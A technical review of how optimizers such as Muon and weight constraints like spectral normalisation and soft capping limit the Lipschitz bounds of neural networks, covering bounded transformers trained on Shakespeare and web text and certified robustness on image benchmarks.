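AdamW, the most common optimizer, divides the recent average gradient of each entry in a weight matrix by that entry's typical gradient size, so every entry changes by roughly the learning rate. The spectral norm of the whole change still depends on the signs of those changes. In a 768 × 768 matrix with a learning rate of 0.001, the norm is about 0.055 if the signs are random and 0.768, about 14 times as large, if they are all the same.

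Spectral norms can grow quickly in practice. *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked one attention matrix in a 94-million-parameter transformer whose weight matrices are products of smaller ones. Its spectral norm grew explosively over 8,000 steps of training with AdamW.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the momentum matrix. At each step, it sets all the matrix's singular values to 1 without changing the singular vectors. It then multiplies the result by the learning rate η, so the step has spectral norm η whatever the gradients were.

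An exact calculation would be too slow, so Muon repeats a polynomial step similar to Björck's method. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, point out that very small singular values do not reach 1. This does not harm a bound, because it only makes the step smaller in some directions. Overshooting 1 does matter, because it makes the step larger. In their largest runs, Newhouse and colleagues use a polynomial that can raise singular values to 1.145, so they allow for steps of up to 1.145 · η and add another 5% for rounding errors.

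### The limit from weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, by multiplying each matrix by 1 − λη, where λ sets the strength. If a matrix has spectral norm w and the optimizer then adds a step of norm at most η, the new norm is at most

w · (1 − λη) + η.

For w = 1/λ, this equals 1/λ. A smaller norm therefore stays below 1/λ, and a larger one moves towards it, because each step multiplies the excess over 1/λ by at most 1 − λη. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the limit is 10. A norm of 12 falls to at most 11.98 after one step and loses at least half of its excess after 69 steps. The derivation fails for AdamW because η does not limit the spectral norm of its step.

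Chen, Li and Liu (2025) prove in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon with weight decay in effect minimises the loss subject to this limit. In their experiments with ResNet-18, a small image network, with λ = 2, singular values that started above the limit of 0.5 fell below it within about 400 steps and stayed there. The limit also held in a vision transformer and in language models with 100 and 300 million parameters. In a language model with 500 million parameters trained with AdamW, the query, key and value matrices showed no sign of such a limit.

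But λ = 2 is much stronger than usual. Large-scale training with Muon often uses λ = 0.1, which limits each matrix's spectral norm to 10. For 24 matrices in sequence, the Lipschitz bound can then be as large as 10²⁴.

### Seven ways to limit a matrix

Newhouse and colleagues compare seven rules for controlling the size of a matrix after each optimizer step. They measure size in the matrix norm that matches root-mean-square lengths, and they scale Muon's steps accordingly. The table shows how each rule changes a matrix with singular values 1.1, 1.05 and 0.2 when the intended limit is 1. Both kinds of weight decay shrink their targets by 10%.

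| Method | Singular values afterwards | Guaranteed limit with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.99, 0.95, 0.18 | Yes, 1/λ |
| Spectral weight decay | 0.99, 1.05, 0.20 | None set in advance |
| Spectral normalisation | 1.00, 0.95, 0.18 | Yes, if the norm is exact |
| Stiefel projection | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | Yes, apart from approximation errors |
| Spectral hammer | 1.00, 1.05, 0.20 | No |
| Soft capping | 1.00, 0.97, 0.20 | Yes |
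| Hard capping | 1.00, 1.00, 0.20 | Yes, apart from approximation errors |

Weight decay and spectral normalisation both shrink the small singular values along with the large ones. Stiefel projection replaces the matrix with one whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, which sets all singular values to 1. This enlarges the small ones, so the matrix can no longer weaken unimportant directions.

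Spectral weight decay and the spectral hammer change only the largest singular value. The hammer sets it exactly to the limit, but in the example the second-largest, 1.05, is still above the limit. Changing only one singular value is a serious weakness with Muon, whose steps can raise all of them at once. AdamW's steps tend to act on a few directions, and the hammer was the most competitive method with AdamW, although it does not guarantee that every singular value stays within the limit.

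The two capping methods reduce large singular values and leave small ones nearly unchanged. They do this without computing the singular values, by applying a polynomial with only odd powers to the whole matrix. For example, W − αWWᵀW turns each singular value s into s − αs³ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged.

### Soft and hard capping

Soft capping applies two such polynomials in turn:

y = s − αs³, then z = y + αy³.

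Small singular values barely change, because the second polynomial adds back almost exactly what the first removed. When a singular value s is large, y is noticeably smaller than s, so αy³ restores only part of the αs³ that was removed.

Suppose the limit is 1 and Muon's step has norm 0.1. A singular value of 1 can then grow to 1.1, and an α of about 0.159 brings it back to 1. The first polynomial reduces 1.1 to 0.888, and the second raises it to 1.000. A singular value of 0.2 barely changes, becoming 0.1987 and then 0.19998.

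In general, let k be the largest value that a singular value can reach after weight decay and the step. Then α is the smallest positive solution of

k − 3k⁵α² + 3k⁷α³ − k⁹α⁴ = σ_max,

where σ_max is the limit. Newhouse and colleagues solve this equation again whenever the learning rate changes. If α stayed at 0.159 while the step shrank to 0.001, capping would remove more than the step could add, and large singular values would drift down to about 0.42. The correct α for that step is about 0.018. Even so, the weights can shrink slightly late in training, because α assumes that each step pushes the largest singular value straight up.

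Newhouse and colleagues state a theorem that soft capping with this α keeps a matrix within the limit. Their proof covers only the largest possible singular value and assumes that smaller ones end up lower. That assumption holds as long as the step is less than about 31% of the limit. With a limit of 1 and a step of 0.5, the equation gives α = 0.185, which reduces a singular value of 1.5 to 1 but reduces one of 1.34 only to 1.03, above the limit. An α of 0.2 would keep both below 1. This gap in the proof does not affect the best soft-capped network on CIFAR-10, whose steps were at most 7% of its limit.

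Hard capping replaces each singular value s with

½ · (σ_max + s − |σ_max − s|),

which is σ_max if s is larger and s otherwise. Muon's method for setting singular values to 1 can also compute the absolute value, so the code already exists. It makes a small error of fixed size, and late in training, when the steps are tiny, these errors can add up.

### The sweep of 2,400 training runs

Newhouse and colleagues trained about 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare text, varying the optimizer, method, limit and learning rate. For each method and each range of Lipschitz bounds, they plotted only the run with the lowest loss on held-out data.

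On both tasks, Muon reached lower losses at lower bounds than AdamW. Spectral normalisation and soft capping performed best for a given bound. On CIFAR-10, Newhouse and colleagues also compared all seven methods under Muon, with ordinary weight decay as the baseline. Only spectral normalisation, soft capping and hard capping came within 1 percentage point of the baseline's accuracy, and they did so with lower bounds. The other methods came within 4 points.

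The best limit per matrix in these three cases was 5 or 6, well above 1. Three matrices with a limit of 6 allow a Lipschitz bound of up to 216, so even a small network gave up much of its possible robustness for accuracy.

The evidence for Muon's advantage is good but comes from small models. The CIFAR-10 runs used a single random seed, and Muon had 928 runs to AdamW's 682, which gave it more chances of a good result. The AdamW tests did not include the capping methods, which Newhouse and colleagues designed for Muon. Three members of the group also helped develop Muon.

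### Two networks under attack

To test robustness, Newhouse and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same clean accuracy of about 45%. The network trained with AdamW and weight decay had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8. The one trained with Muon and soft capping at a limit of 3 had a bound of 15.2, below the maximum of 27 for three matrices.

They then searched for adversarial changes of increasing Euclidean size to 2,000 test images. The soft-capped network was more accurate than the AdamW network under larger changes. It gave the correct class a lower average probability on unmodified images, but this probability fell slowly as the changes grew, while the AdamW network's fell abruptly.

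The bounds are for root-mean-square norms. An image has 3,072 values and the output has ten, so multiplying by √(10/3072) gives the Euclidean bounds, about 0.87 for the soft-capped network and 435 for the AdamW network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, certifying an image at radius 36/255 would take a margin of 0.17 for the soft-capped network and 87 for the AdamW network. To match the soft-capped network's certificates, the AdamW network would need margins about 500 times larger, which is unlikely.

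Newhouse and colleagues report accuracy under attack but no certified accuracy. The networks also differ in their optimizer, so the test does not show how much of the improvement comes from capping. The 45% accuracy is far below that of 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks such as BRONet, although a plain fully connected network would not be expected to match them.

### When the limit is only approximate

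Spectral normalisation needs the spectral norm of every matrix at every step. Newhouse and colleagues estimated it with only two rounds of power iteration in their larger language models. These estimates were too low, so dividing by them shrank the matrices too little, and the matrices' norms exceeded the chosen limit by about 10%.

If each of three matrices in sequence exceeds its norm limit by 10%, the Lipschitz bound calculated from those limits is too small by a factor of 1.33. A certified radius reported as 36/255 is then valid only up to 27/255. For 24 matrices in sequence, the factor is about 9.8.

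A certificate should use upper bounds on the norms of the final matrices, which Gram iteration provides. Better estimates during training would also help, and they take little compute because the direction that a matrix stretches most changes little between steps. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts each power iteration from the previous step's result, so a few rounds are enough. LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) avoids most of the problem with updates that keep its matrices nearly orthogonal.

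### Clipping attention scores and updates

Developers of large language models also constrain weights, but mainly to prevent loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on its one-trillion-parameter model, introduces MuonClip, which combines the Muon optimizer with a rule called QK-Clip. If the largest attention score S in a head exceeds a threshold t, the rule multiplies the query matrix by γʳ and the key matrix by γ¹⁻ʳ, where γ = t/S and r sets how the two matrices share the reduction. This multiplies all the head's scores by γ. For example, if S = 200, t = 100 and r = ½, then γ = 0.5 and each matrix is multiplied by about 0.71.

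Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a later large model, adopts the rule with a threshold of 100 but checks the scores only every ten steps. It raises the threshold to 200 for training on texts of 256,000 tokens.

QK-Clip gives no Lipschitz bound. It rescales weights based on the attention scores that occur in training, so other inputs can produce larger scores, and it does not limit the value and feed-forward matrices. A threshold of 100 is also high for certification. In the earlier example with the tokens 0, 10 and −10, no score exceeds 100, yet the slope is 67.

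The rule doesn't always keep training stable either. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) tested it on small models with thresholds of 30 and 100. The rule did about as well as the alternatives at the lowest learning rate, but failed to prevent instability at the highest.

Other methods limit the step instead of the weights. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) reduces the large singular values of an optimizer's update and proves that, together with weight decay, this amounts to limiting the spectral norm of the weights. The 1/λ argument therefore extends beyond Muon. If clipping keeps the norm of every step below c · η, the limit on the weights' spectral norm is c/λ. The method worked in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

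*Musec* (2026) clips the singular values of the momentum matrix. When used to train a language model at a high learning rate of 0.5, it converged at every clipping threshold tested, while Muon and MuonClip diverged.

### Fixing the norm of every matrix

Stiefel projection corrects a matrix after the step. Other methods choose the step so that the matrix stays close to the Stiefel manifold, much as LipNeXt's updates follow the surface of orthogonal matrices. Practical versions of Muon do this with an inner loop that searches for the best update along the manifold at every training step, followed by a correction that puts the matrix back on it, according to *Infeasible Momentum Orthogonalized Methods for Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026). *Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update* (2026) gives a formula for the update that would make the inner loop unnecessary.

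The Stiefel constraint may suit some layers better than others. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) compared it with a looser constraint that leaves column lengths free and so allows larger singular values. Training was unstable when the attention matrices had the looser constraint and the feed-forward matrices had the Stiefel constraint.

Xie and colleagues fix only the largest singular value of each matrix and let the others vary below it. Their optimizer looks for the Muon-like step that reduces the loss fastest without changing the spectral norm, and then rescales the matrix to remove the small remaining error. They trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens:

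| Optimizer | Average accuracy on eight tests | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 54.8% | 6.73 s |
| Muon | 55.3% | 6.88 s |
| Muon with simple rescaling | 56.2% | 6.95 s |
| Full method | 56.4% | 7.67 s |

Simple rescaling, which is essentially spectral normalisation, achieves most of the gain and takes 1% more time than Muon, while the full method takes 11% more. These results suggest that a fixed spectral norm need not hurt a language model of this size and may help slightly.

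Xie and colleagues' results do not show that a model with a small Lipschitz bound would perform as well as theirs. They got the best results when they fixed the norms at about twice the value that preserves root-mean-square lengths, and a factor of two in each layer compounds quickly with depth. Their models also keep RMSNorm and query-key normalisation, which can be very steep for inputs near zero, and the researchers do not calculate a Lipschitz bound.

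## Language models trained under an enforced bound

Limiting the weight matrices gives a Lipschitz bound for a whole transformer only if its attention, residual connections and activation functions have bounds too. Newhouse and colleagues trained such transformers on Shakespeare and internet text, limiting every weight matrix at every step. A small model did well on Shakespeare with a bound below 2. On internet text, a model with a bound of 10 was far less accurate than an ordinary transformer, and the model that matched the ordinary one's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

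### The architecture

Two parts of the design come from *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to make a learning rate tuned on a small network reusable on larger ones. The paper gives each part of a network a Lipschitz bound, called its sensitivity, and combines these bounds by multiplying or adding them. For linear layers, the bound assumes that the matrix has a norm of at most 1. Large and colleagues start training with such matrices but do not enforce this limit during training, and they suggest doing so as future work.

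The first part is an averaged residual connection. In a network with N residual connections, each one computes

(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · f(x)

instead of x + f(x). If f is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole step. With N = 24, the direct path keeps (23/24)²⁴, or about 36%, of the original signal, while equal averaging would leave almost none.

The second part is a smaller scale for the attention scores. Ordinary attention divides the dot product of a query and a key by √d, where d is the number of entries in each, because two vectors of d random entries of size about 1 have a dot product of about √d. But two such vectors that point the same way have a dot product of d. With d = 128, dividing by √d leaves a score of 11.3, while dividing by d leaves 1. Large and colleagues divide by d, so scores stay between −1 and 1 as long as queries and keys have a root-mean-square (RMS) size of at most 1.

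A head restricted in this way can hardly single out a token. If one of 1,000 tokens has a score of 1 and the rest have −1, that token gets only 0.7% of the attention weight. Training can make the head more selective by scaling up the query and key matrices, but this raises the bound.

Newhouse and colleagues also multiply the attention output by 1/3, because a change in the input reaches the output through the queries, the keys and the values, and the three effects can add up. They replace the squared ReLU activation, whose slope grows without limit, with GELU divided by its maximum slope, 1.1289.

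Large and colleagues kept layer normalisation, but Newhouse and colleagues remove it, along with query-key normalisation and a function that squashes the final scores. Instead, they cap the RMS size of every word vector at 1. This limits the tokens' size at the first layer, but in later layers their size depends on the weight matrices.

### The attention bound

Let q, k and v be the queries, keys and values of one head, and let double bars stand for the max-RMS norm, the largest RMS size of any token's vector. The head computes F = softmax(q kᵀ / d) · v. Newhouse and colleagues prove that small changes Δq, Δk and Δv change the output by at most

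max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)) · (‖Δq‖ + ‖Δk‖ + ‖Δv‖).

The proof treats the values and the attention weights separately. Let P be the matrix of attention weights.

1. The change in the output is P · Δv + ΔP · v.
2. P · Δv is a weighted average of the changes in the values, so its norm is at most ‖Δv‖.
3. For token i, the size of ΔP · v is at most ‖v‖ times the sum of the absolute changes in that token's weights.
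4. Differentiating softmax gives ΔP_ij = P_ij · ( Δq_i · (k_j − k̄) + q_i · (Δk_j − Δk̄) ) / d, where k̄ and Δk̄ are averages under token i's weights.
5. The dot product of two vectors with d entries is at most d times the product of their RMS sizes. This d cancels the division by d.
6. The weighted average distance of the keys from their mean is at most ‖k‖, because a variance never exceeds the average square. In the same way, the changes in the keys contribute at most ‖Δk‖.
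7. The absolute changes in a token's weights therefore add up to at most ‖Δq‖ · ‖k‖ + ‖q‖ · ‖Δk‖.

Adding the parts gives ‖Δv‖ + ‖v‖ · ‖k‖ · ‖Δq‖ + ‖v‖ · ‖q‖ · ‖Δk‖, and replacing the coefficients of ‖Δv‖, ‖Δq‖ and ‖Δk‖ with the largest of the three gives the theorem. Newhouse and colleagues take the inequality in the seventh step from Large and colleagues. Franz Cesista, a member of the group, derives it for a more general form of attention on his blog, leloykun.

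The theorem also covers masked attention, and it holds for large input changes as well as small ones, provided both inputs are within the same size limits. If queries, keys and values all have norms of at most 1, the bound for F is 1 for any number of tokens. The √n in the Euclidean bound of Castin and colleagues disappears because the max-RMS norm measures only the output that changes most.

For the one-dimensional tokens 0, 10 and −10 with all weights equal to 1, the theorem gives a bound of 100, which triples to 300 because each token serves as query, key and value. The actual slope at these tokens is about 68 in this norm.

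The theorem covers one head, but the limits apply to query, key and value matrices that serve all heads. If a query of RMS size 1 has all its non-zero entries in one of four heads, its RMS size within that head is 2. Suppose the keys and values are concentrated in the same way, one token is zero, and many others are split evenly between two opposite vectors. With all matrix norms at 1, moving the zero token by a small distance can then move the attention output 4/3 as far, although the single-head calculation allows it to move no farther than the token. Newhouse and colleagues do not discuss this, so their bounds may be too small unless their code corrects for it. With six heads and norms of 1, the bound of 10 would be too small by a factor of at most about 6.

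### Calculating the bound layer by layer

The algorithm tracks two numbers through the network. R is the largest RMS size a token can have, and L is the Lipschitz bound so far. Both start at 1.

1. For an attention step, the output size is at most ⅓ · ‖W_O‖ · ‖W_V‖ · R. The step's Lipschitz bound is ⅓ · ‖W_O‖ · (‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖ + ‖W_V‖) · max(1, ‖W_V‖ · max(‖W_Q‖, ‖W_K‖) · R²).
2. For a feed-forward step with matrices W₁ and W₂, the output size is at most ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · R / 1.1289, and the Lipschitz bound is ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖.
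3. After either step, replace R with (1 − 1/N) · R plus 1/N times the output size, and multiply L by 1 − 1/N plus 1/N times the step's Lipschitz bound.
4. At the end, multiply L by the norm of the output matrix and by the factor that scales the final scores.

Newhouse and colleagues print two of these formulas differently. They omit the factor ⅓ from the attention output's size, which only loosens the bound. They also divide the feed-forward step's Lipschitz bound by 1.1289, although the rescaled GELU already has a constant of 1. This makes the resulting bound too small, by about 6% for a model with 12 feed-forward steps and norms of 1.

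If every matrix norm is 1, R never exceeds 1 and L stays at 1 at any depth. A norm limit above 1 raises L both by raising every step's bound and by letting the tokens grow, which makes later attention steps steeper.

### The Shakespeare model

The smaller model predicts the next character and has 2 million parameters, three layers, four heads and 256-dimensional tokens. Newhouse and colleagues trained it with Muon for 2,000 steps on sequences of 256 characters.

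With a Lipschitz bound below 2, Newhouse and colleagues' model reached 60% accuracy and a loss of 1.29 on held-out text. The baseline, from Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a small public codebase for training language models, has a loss of 1.47. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 27.5% and 23.0% for the correct character. The baseline has twice as many layers, wider token vectors and 2.5 times as many training steps, but it used AdamW, and Newhouse and colleagues warn that it may not have been carefully tuned. They chose their own model from a large sweep by its loss on the held-out text, which also slightly favours it. The lowest loss in the sweep was 1.20, from a model with a bound below 6.02.

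The result shows that a transformer can learn a small task well under a small bound, but it gives little evidence of how the bounded model would compare with an equally well-tuned ordinary one.

It is also unclear why the bound is below 2. Newhouse and colleagues write that this performance required raising the limit on each matrix to around 2. If every matrix reached that limit, the algorithm would give a bound of about 1,000 even before the output layer. The published bound was presumably calculated from the final weights. Some of these may have stayed well below the limit because the output matrix of each block starts at zero. In that case, the training procedure did not guarantee the bound in advance.

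Newhouse and colleagues also had to set each residual layer's learning rate to half that of the layer after it, so that later layers trained more than earlier ones. They cannot explain why this was necessary.

### The models trained on internet text

The larger models have 145 million parameters, 12 attention steps and 12 feed-forward steps. They are based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. The baseline that Newhouse and colleagues used, a record from this contest, trains on 0.7 billion tokens in about three minutes on eight H100 processors. Accuracy here means how often the model's most likely next token is correct.

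| Model | Limit per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 0.7B | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Modula baseline | none | none | 0.7B | 37.4% | 3.491 | 1,464 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7B | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7B | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Hard capping | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7B | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
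| Soft capping | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7B | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7B | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
| Bounded design without limits | none | none | 0.7B | diverged | diverged | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8B | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

Modula is the software library of Large and colleagues. Newhouse and colleagues do not describe this baseline further, but it presumably keeps normalisation.

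The model with a bound of 10 has a loss of 5.047, which makes it about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. Raising the limit from 1 to 8 recovers most of the accuracy but increases the bound by about a hundred orders of magnitude.

The model with a limit of 16 matches the baseline's loss only after training on four times as many tokens. An ordinary model trained on the same 2.8 billion tokens would presumably do better than 39.4%, so the bounded model learns less from the same amount of data. Karpathy's original training run needed 8.9 billion tokens to reach the baseline's loss. According to *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), the speedrun now reaches a loss of 3.28 in 1,530 steps, compared with about 1,770 for the LipsFormer run on 0.7 billion tokens.

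The LipsFormer result is weak evidence about that design. Newhouse and colleagues trained it with Muon to give it a fair chance, since AdamW reached only 22.7%. However, they also used a DropPath probability of 0.5, which is high for such a short run. They report its loss as 4.13 in the table but 3.61 in the appendix.

The best evidence for the weight limits is that a model with averaged residual connections and score scaling but no normalisation diverged without the limits and trained without a problem with them. Weight norms can also grow large in models that keep their normalisation. *Musec* reports that spectral norms in a GPT-2-style model trained with Muon at a high learning rate reached 300 to 400, while clipping kept them below 10.

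### Where a bound of 10²⁶⁴ comes from

A rough hand calculation, assuming N = 24 and every matrix norm exactly 16, reproduces the size of the exponent. It applies the algorithm to one attention step and the feed-forward step after it, with input tokens of RMS size at most R.

The attention output has a size of at most ⅓ · 16 · 16 · R, or about 85R. The residual connection adds 1/24 of this output to 23/24 of the input, so the result has a size of at most about 4.5R. The feed-forward step multiplies the size by up to 256/1.1289, or about 227, and its residual connection reduces this factor to about 10.4. Together the two steps can enlarge tokens by a factor of up to 4.5 · 10.4, or about 47.

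The queries, keys and values have sizes of up to 16R, so the theorem gives 256R² for the head alone. Multiplying by ⅓, by 16 for the output matrix and by 48 for the three input matrices gives 65,536R². The residual connection divides this by 24, which leaves about 2,730R². R is 1 in the first pair of steps and grows by a factor of 47 with each pair, reaching 47¹¹ in the twelfth. Across the twelve pairs, R² therefore contributes 47⁰ × 47² × … × 47²² = 47¹³².

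| Part of the bound | Rough size |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, 2,730¹² | 10⁴¹ |
| Growth of the tokens, 47¹³² | 10²²¹ |
| Feed-forward steps, 10.4¹² | 10¹² |
| Total | 10²⁷⁴ |

This is ten orders of magnitude above the published figure, but the calculation is extremely sensitive to the norms. Using 15.3 instead of 16 gives 10²⁶⁴. Newhouse and colleagues saw their spectral normalisation overshoot by 10%, and norms 10% above 16 give about 10²⁹⁶. A limit of 8 gives 10¹³⁷, close to the published 10¹³⁴. The soft-capped model's 10¹¹⁰ corresponds to an average norm of about 6.7, which is consistent with soft capping's tendency to shrink weights late in training.

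Most of the exponent comes from growth in the size of the tokens. Each pair of steps multiplies the sizes in all later pairs, and attention squares them, so if every pair enlarged the tokens by the same factor, the exponent would grow roughly with the square of the depth. With norms of 16, six pairs of steps give about 10⁹⁶, twelve give 10²⁷⁴ and twenty-four give 10⁷⁵⁴. Doubling the depth multiplies the exponent by a little less than three rather than four, because each residual branch then has a smaller share and enlarges the tokens less. If the bound per layer were fixed, doubling the depth would only double the exponent.

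### The activations that occur in practice

By the same calculation, tokens could reach an RMS size of about 10²⁰ by the last layer. When Newhouse and colleagues ran a batch of 393,000 tokens through the trained model, the largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the speedrun baseline. Part of that difference may come from the speedrun's activation function, since squaring an input of 385 gives about 148,000 and the Modula baseline's largest activation is only 1,464.

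Small activations on ordinary text do not lower the proven bound, because some other input could produce larger ones. Even with a proof that no token could exceed an RMS size of 160, the hand calculation would still give a bound of about 10¹⁰⁰. A limit of 1 would give 10⁵³, because matrices of norm 16 make attention steep even for small tokens.

The true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller than any of these figures. Newhouse and colleagues did not search for inputs where the model's output changes steeply, as Kim and colleagues did for a single attention head, so there is no lower bound to compare with the upper bound.

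The small activations may be more useful for training and for low-precision arithmetic, which takes less compute. A number format with few bits covers a narrow range, and a value of 148,480 can overflow it. Newhouse and colleagues ran the matrix multiplications inside attention and the feed-forward steps in an 8-bit format, but they leave a proper test to future work. Low-precision arithmetic would be a problem for certificates, because the bound assumes exact calculation.

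Xie and colleagues found a similar effect at 1.7 billion parameters. With a fixed spectral norm for each matrix, activations stayed at a constant size throughout training, while with AdamW they were about 100 times larger in some places. Their models keep normalisation, so the results do not show that weight limits alone would be enough at that scale.

### What a bound of 10 proves about swapping a token

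The Lipschitz bound applies to the map from a sequence of word vectors to the scores the model gives about 50,000 possible next tokens at each position. Each word vector has an RMS size of 1, and two unrelated ones are nearly perpendicular, so they are about 1.41 apart. A bound of 10 therefore guarantees that replacing one word with an unrelated one changes the scores at any position by at most about 14.1 in RMS size.

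This guarantee is weak because an RMS change is an average over 50,000 scores. An RMS change of 14.1 that falls entirely on two scores can close a gap of 14.1 · √2 · √50,000, or about 4,500. In a language model, a lead of 3 already makes the top token 20 times as likely as the next one. With a bound of 10, that lead certifies a distance of only about 0.00095 between word vectors, roughly 1/1,500 of the distance between unrelated words.

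No lead this model can produce is large enough to certify a swap between perpendicular word vectors. The vector entering the output layer has an RMS size of at most 1, and the output layer multiplies scores by 8, so the scores have an RMS size of at most 8. The top token's lead is therefore at most √2 · 8 · √50,000, or about 2,500. Dividing this by √2 · 10 · √50,000 gives a maximum certified distance of 0.8. Comparing only the two tokens' rows of the output matrix would raise the certificates for ordinary leads, but the maximum would still be 0.8. The bound could therefore cover only swaps between words whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.68, and then only with leads far larger than real ones.

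One advantage of the max-RMS norm for text is that a certificate would cover any number of simultaneous word swaps, each within the certified distance. This is because changing every word by 0.001 counts as a move of 0.001, the same as changing one word by that much. However, the bound is no tighter for a single swap than for a change to the whole text.

A certificate for one prediction does not cover a whole generated answer. Suppose a model always picks its most likely token, and one word in the prompt is swapped. If the first generated token stays the same, the inputs to the next prediction still differ only in the swapped word, so certificates for every step would prove that the whole answer stays the same. If one step has no certificate, the proof does not cover the rest of the answer, because the two texts may also differ in the generated words from then on. If the model samples its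 tokens at random, the certificate would instead have to limit how much the probabilities change.

As with sentiment classifiers, some swaps should change the answer, such as replacing "France" with "Germany" in "The capital of France is".

Newhouse and colleagues report no certificates or attack results for their language models. They tested attacks only on the two small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, so there is no direct evidence that the bounded transformers resist altered text better than ordinary ones.

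### Revisions and later work

Newhouse and colleagues released their code and some of the trained models as *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*. The release contains the two image classifiers and a Shakespeare transformer but none of the 145-million-parameter models. It describes the Shakespeare data as word-level, but the paper describes it as character-level, which is the only description that fits a loss near 1.3. The release also cites the paper with "Constants" instead of "Bounds" in the title, and it calls the models "2-Lipschitz" and "10-Lipschitz". The paper now puts "less than" before both numbers, which is more accurate because they are upper limits.

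Checking the larger models means retraining them, which takes 5 to 10 minutes on eight H100 processors. Even so, no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. There also seems to be no larger language model trained with a calculated bound as of that date.

One of two later lines of work uses weight constraints to improve training. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) surveys these methods and concludes that nobody had systematically studied how the constraints interact with normalisation layers and weight decay. These interactions also matter for certification, because keeping normalisation and removing it can each raise the bound.

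On the theoretical side, Furuya and colleagues presented their approximation theorem for bounded transformers at ICML 2026, but it does not show that training would find a good language model among the transformers it covers. The July 2026 review by Luo and colleagues describes L2 attention and LipsFormer in its section on Lipschitz transformers. Both were designed before anyone had enforced a bound on a language model during training.

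## How far bounded models fall short, and why

The table compares the main cases. For language models, clean accuracy is the share of next characters or tokens that the model predicts correctly. A dash marks a missing value.

| Model, year | Attention rule | Bound | Norm | Task | Size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy or bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive L2 attention, 2021 | Distance | Global, attention only | Infinity | Penn Treebank characters | 16 layers | – | No certificate |
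| LipsFormer, 2023 | Cosine | Global if ε is positive | Euclidean | ImageNet | 83M | 84.6% | No certificate |
| OLSA, 2023 | Orthogonal linear maps | 1-Lipschitz attention | Euclidean | Yelp reviews | 3 layers | – | Certified radius 1.733 |
| CertViT, 2023 | Distance | Global | Euclidean | ImageNet | ViT-T/16 | 57.9% | 21.7% at 36/255 |
| JaSMin, 2025 | Dot product | Local | Euclidean | CIFAR-100 | ViT-B | 91.1% | No certificate |
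| LipShiFT, 2025 | None (shifts) | Global | Euclidean | CIFAR-10 | 49M | 73.6% | 65.2% at 36/255 |
| Newhouse and colleagues, 2025 | Rescaled dot product | Global | Max-RMS | Shakespeare characters | 2M | 60% | Bound below 2 |
| The same, limit 1 per matrix | Rescaled dot product | Global | Max-RMS | Internet text | 145M | 21.2% | Bound 10 |
| The same, limit 16 per matrix | Rescaled dot product | Global | Max-RMS | Internet text | 145M | 39.5% | Bound 10²⁶⁴ |
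| LipNeXt, 2026 | None (shifts) | Global | Euclidean | ImageNet | 2B | 57.0% | 41.2% at 36/255 |

Most of these designs bound each layer separately and combine the results, but the bounds serve different purposes. Kim and colleagues used L2 attention to build invertible networks, while LipsFormer is meant to stabilize training and JaSMin is meant to resist attacks. Only OLSA and CertViT combine attention with certificates for individual predictions, and nobody seems to have reproduced either result.

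CertViT and LipNeXt have almost the same clean accuracy on ImageNet, but LipNeXt certifies 72% of the images it classifies correctly, while CertViT certifies only 37%. LipNeXt is several hundred times larger, and its training loss rewards margins that are large relative to the bound.

### The gap on images

CSwin, an ordinary vision transformer with 78 million parameters, reaches 84.2% on ImageNet after training on the same 1.28 million photographs as LipNeXt. LipNeXt has 25 times as many parameters but is 27 points less accurate. The LipNeXt model for radius 1 is 43 points less accurate than CSwin. By 2022, ordinary models also trained on billions of other images had reached about 91%.

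The gap is much smaller with only ten classes. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) used an ordinary classifier to screen generated training images. They took a network pre-trained on 940 million photographs and retrained only its last layer on each small dataset. The table compares its accuracy with that of the best bounded networks, which are LiResNet++, the convolutional network from the same paper, on Tiny ImageNet and LipNeXt on the two CIFAR datasets. All three bounded networks also trained on generated images.

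| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary: clean | Bounded: clean | Bounded: certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 86% | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 82% | 48.4% | 37.0% |

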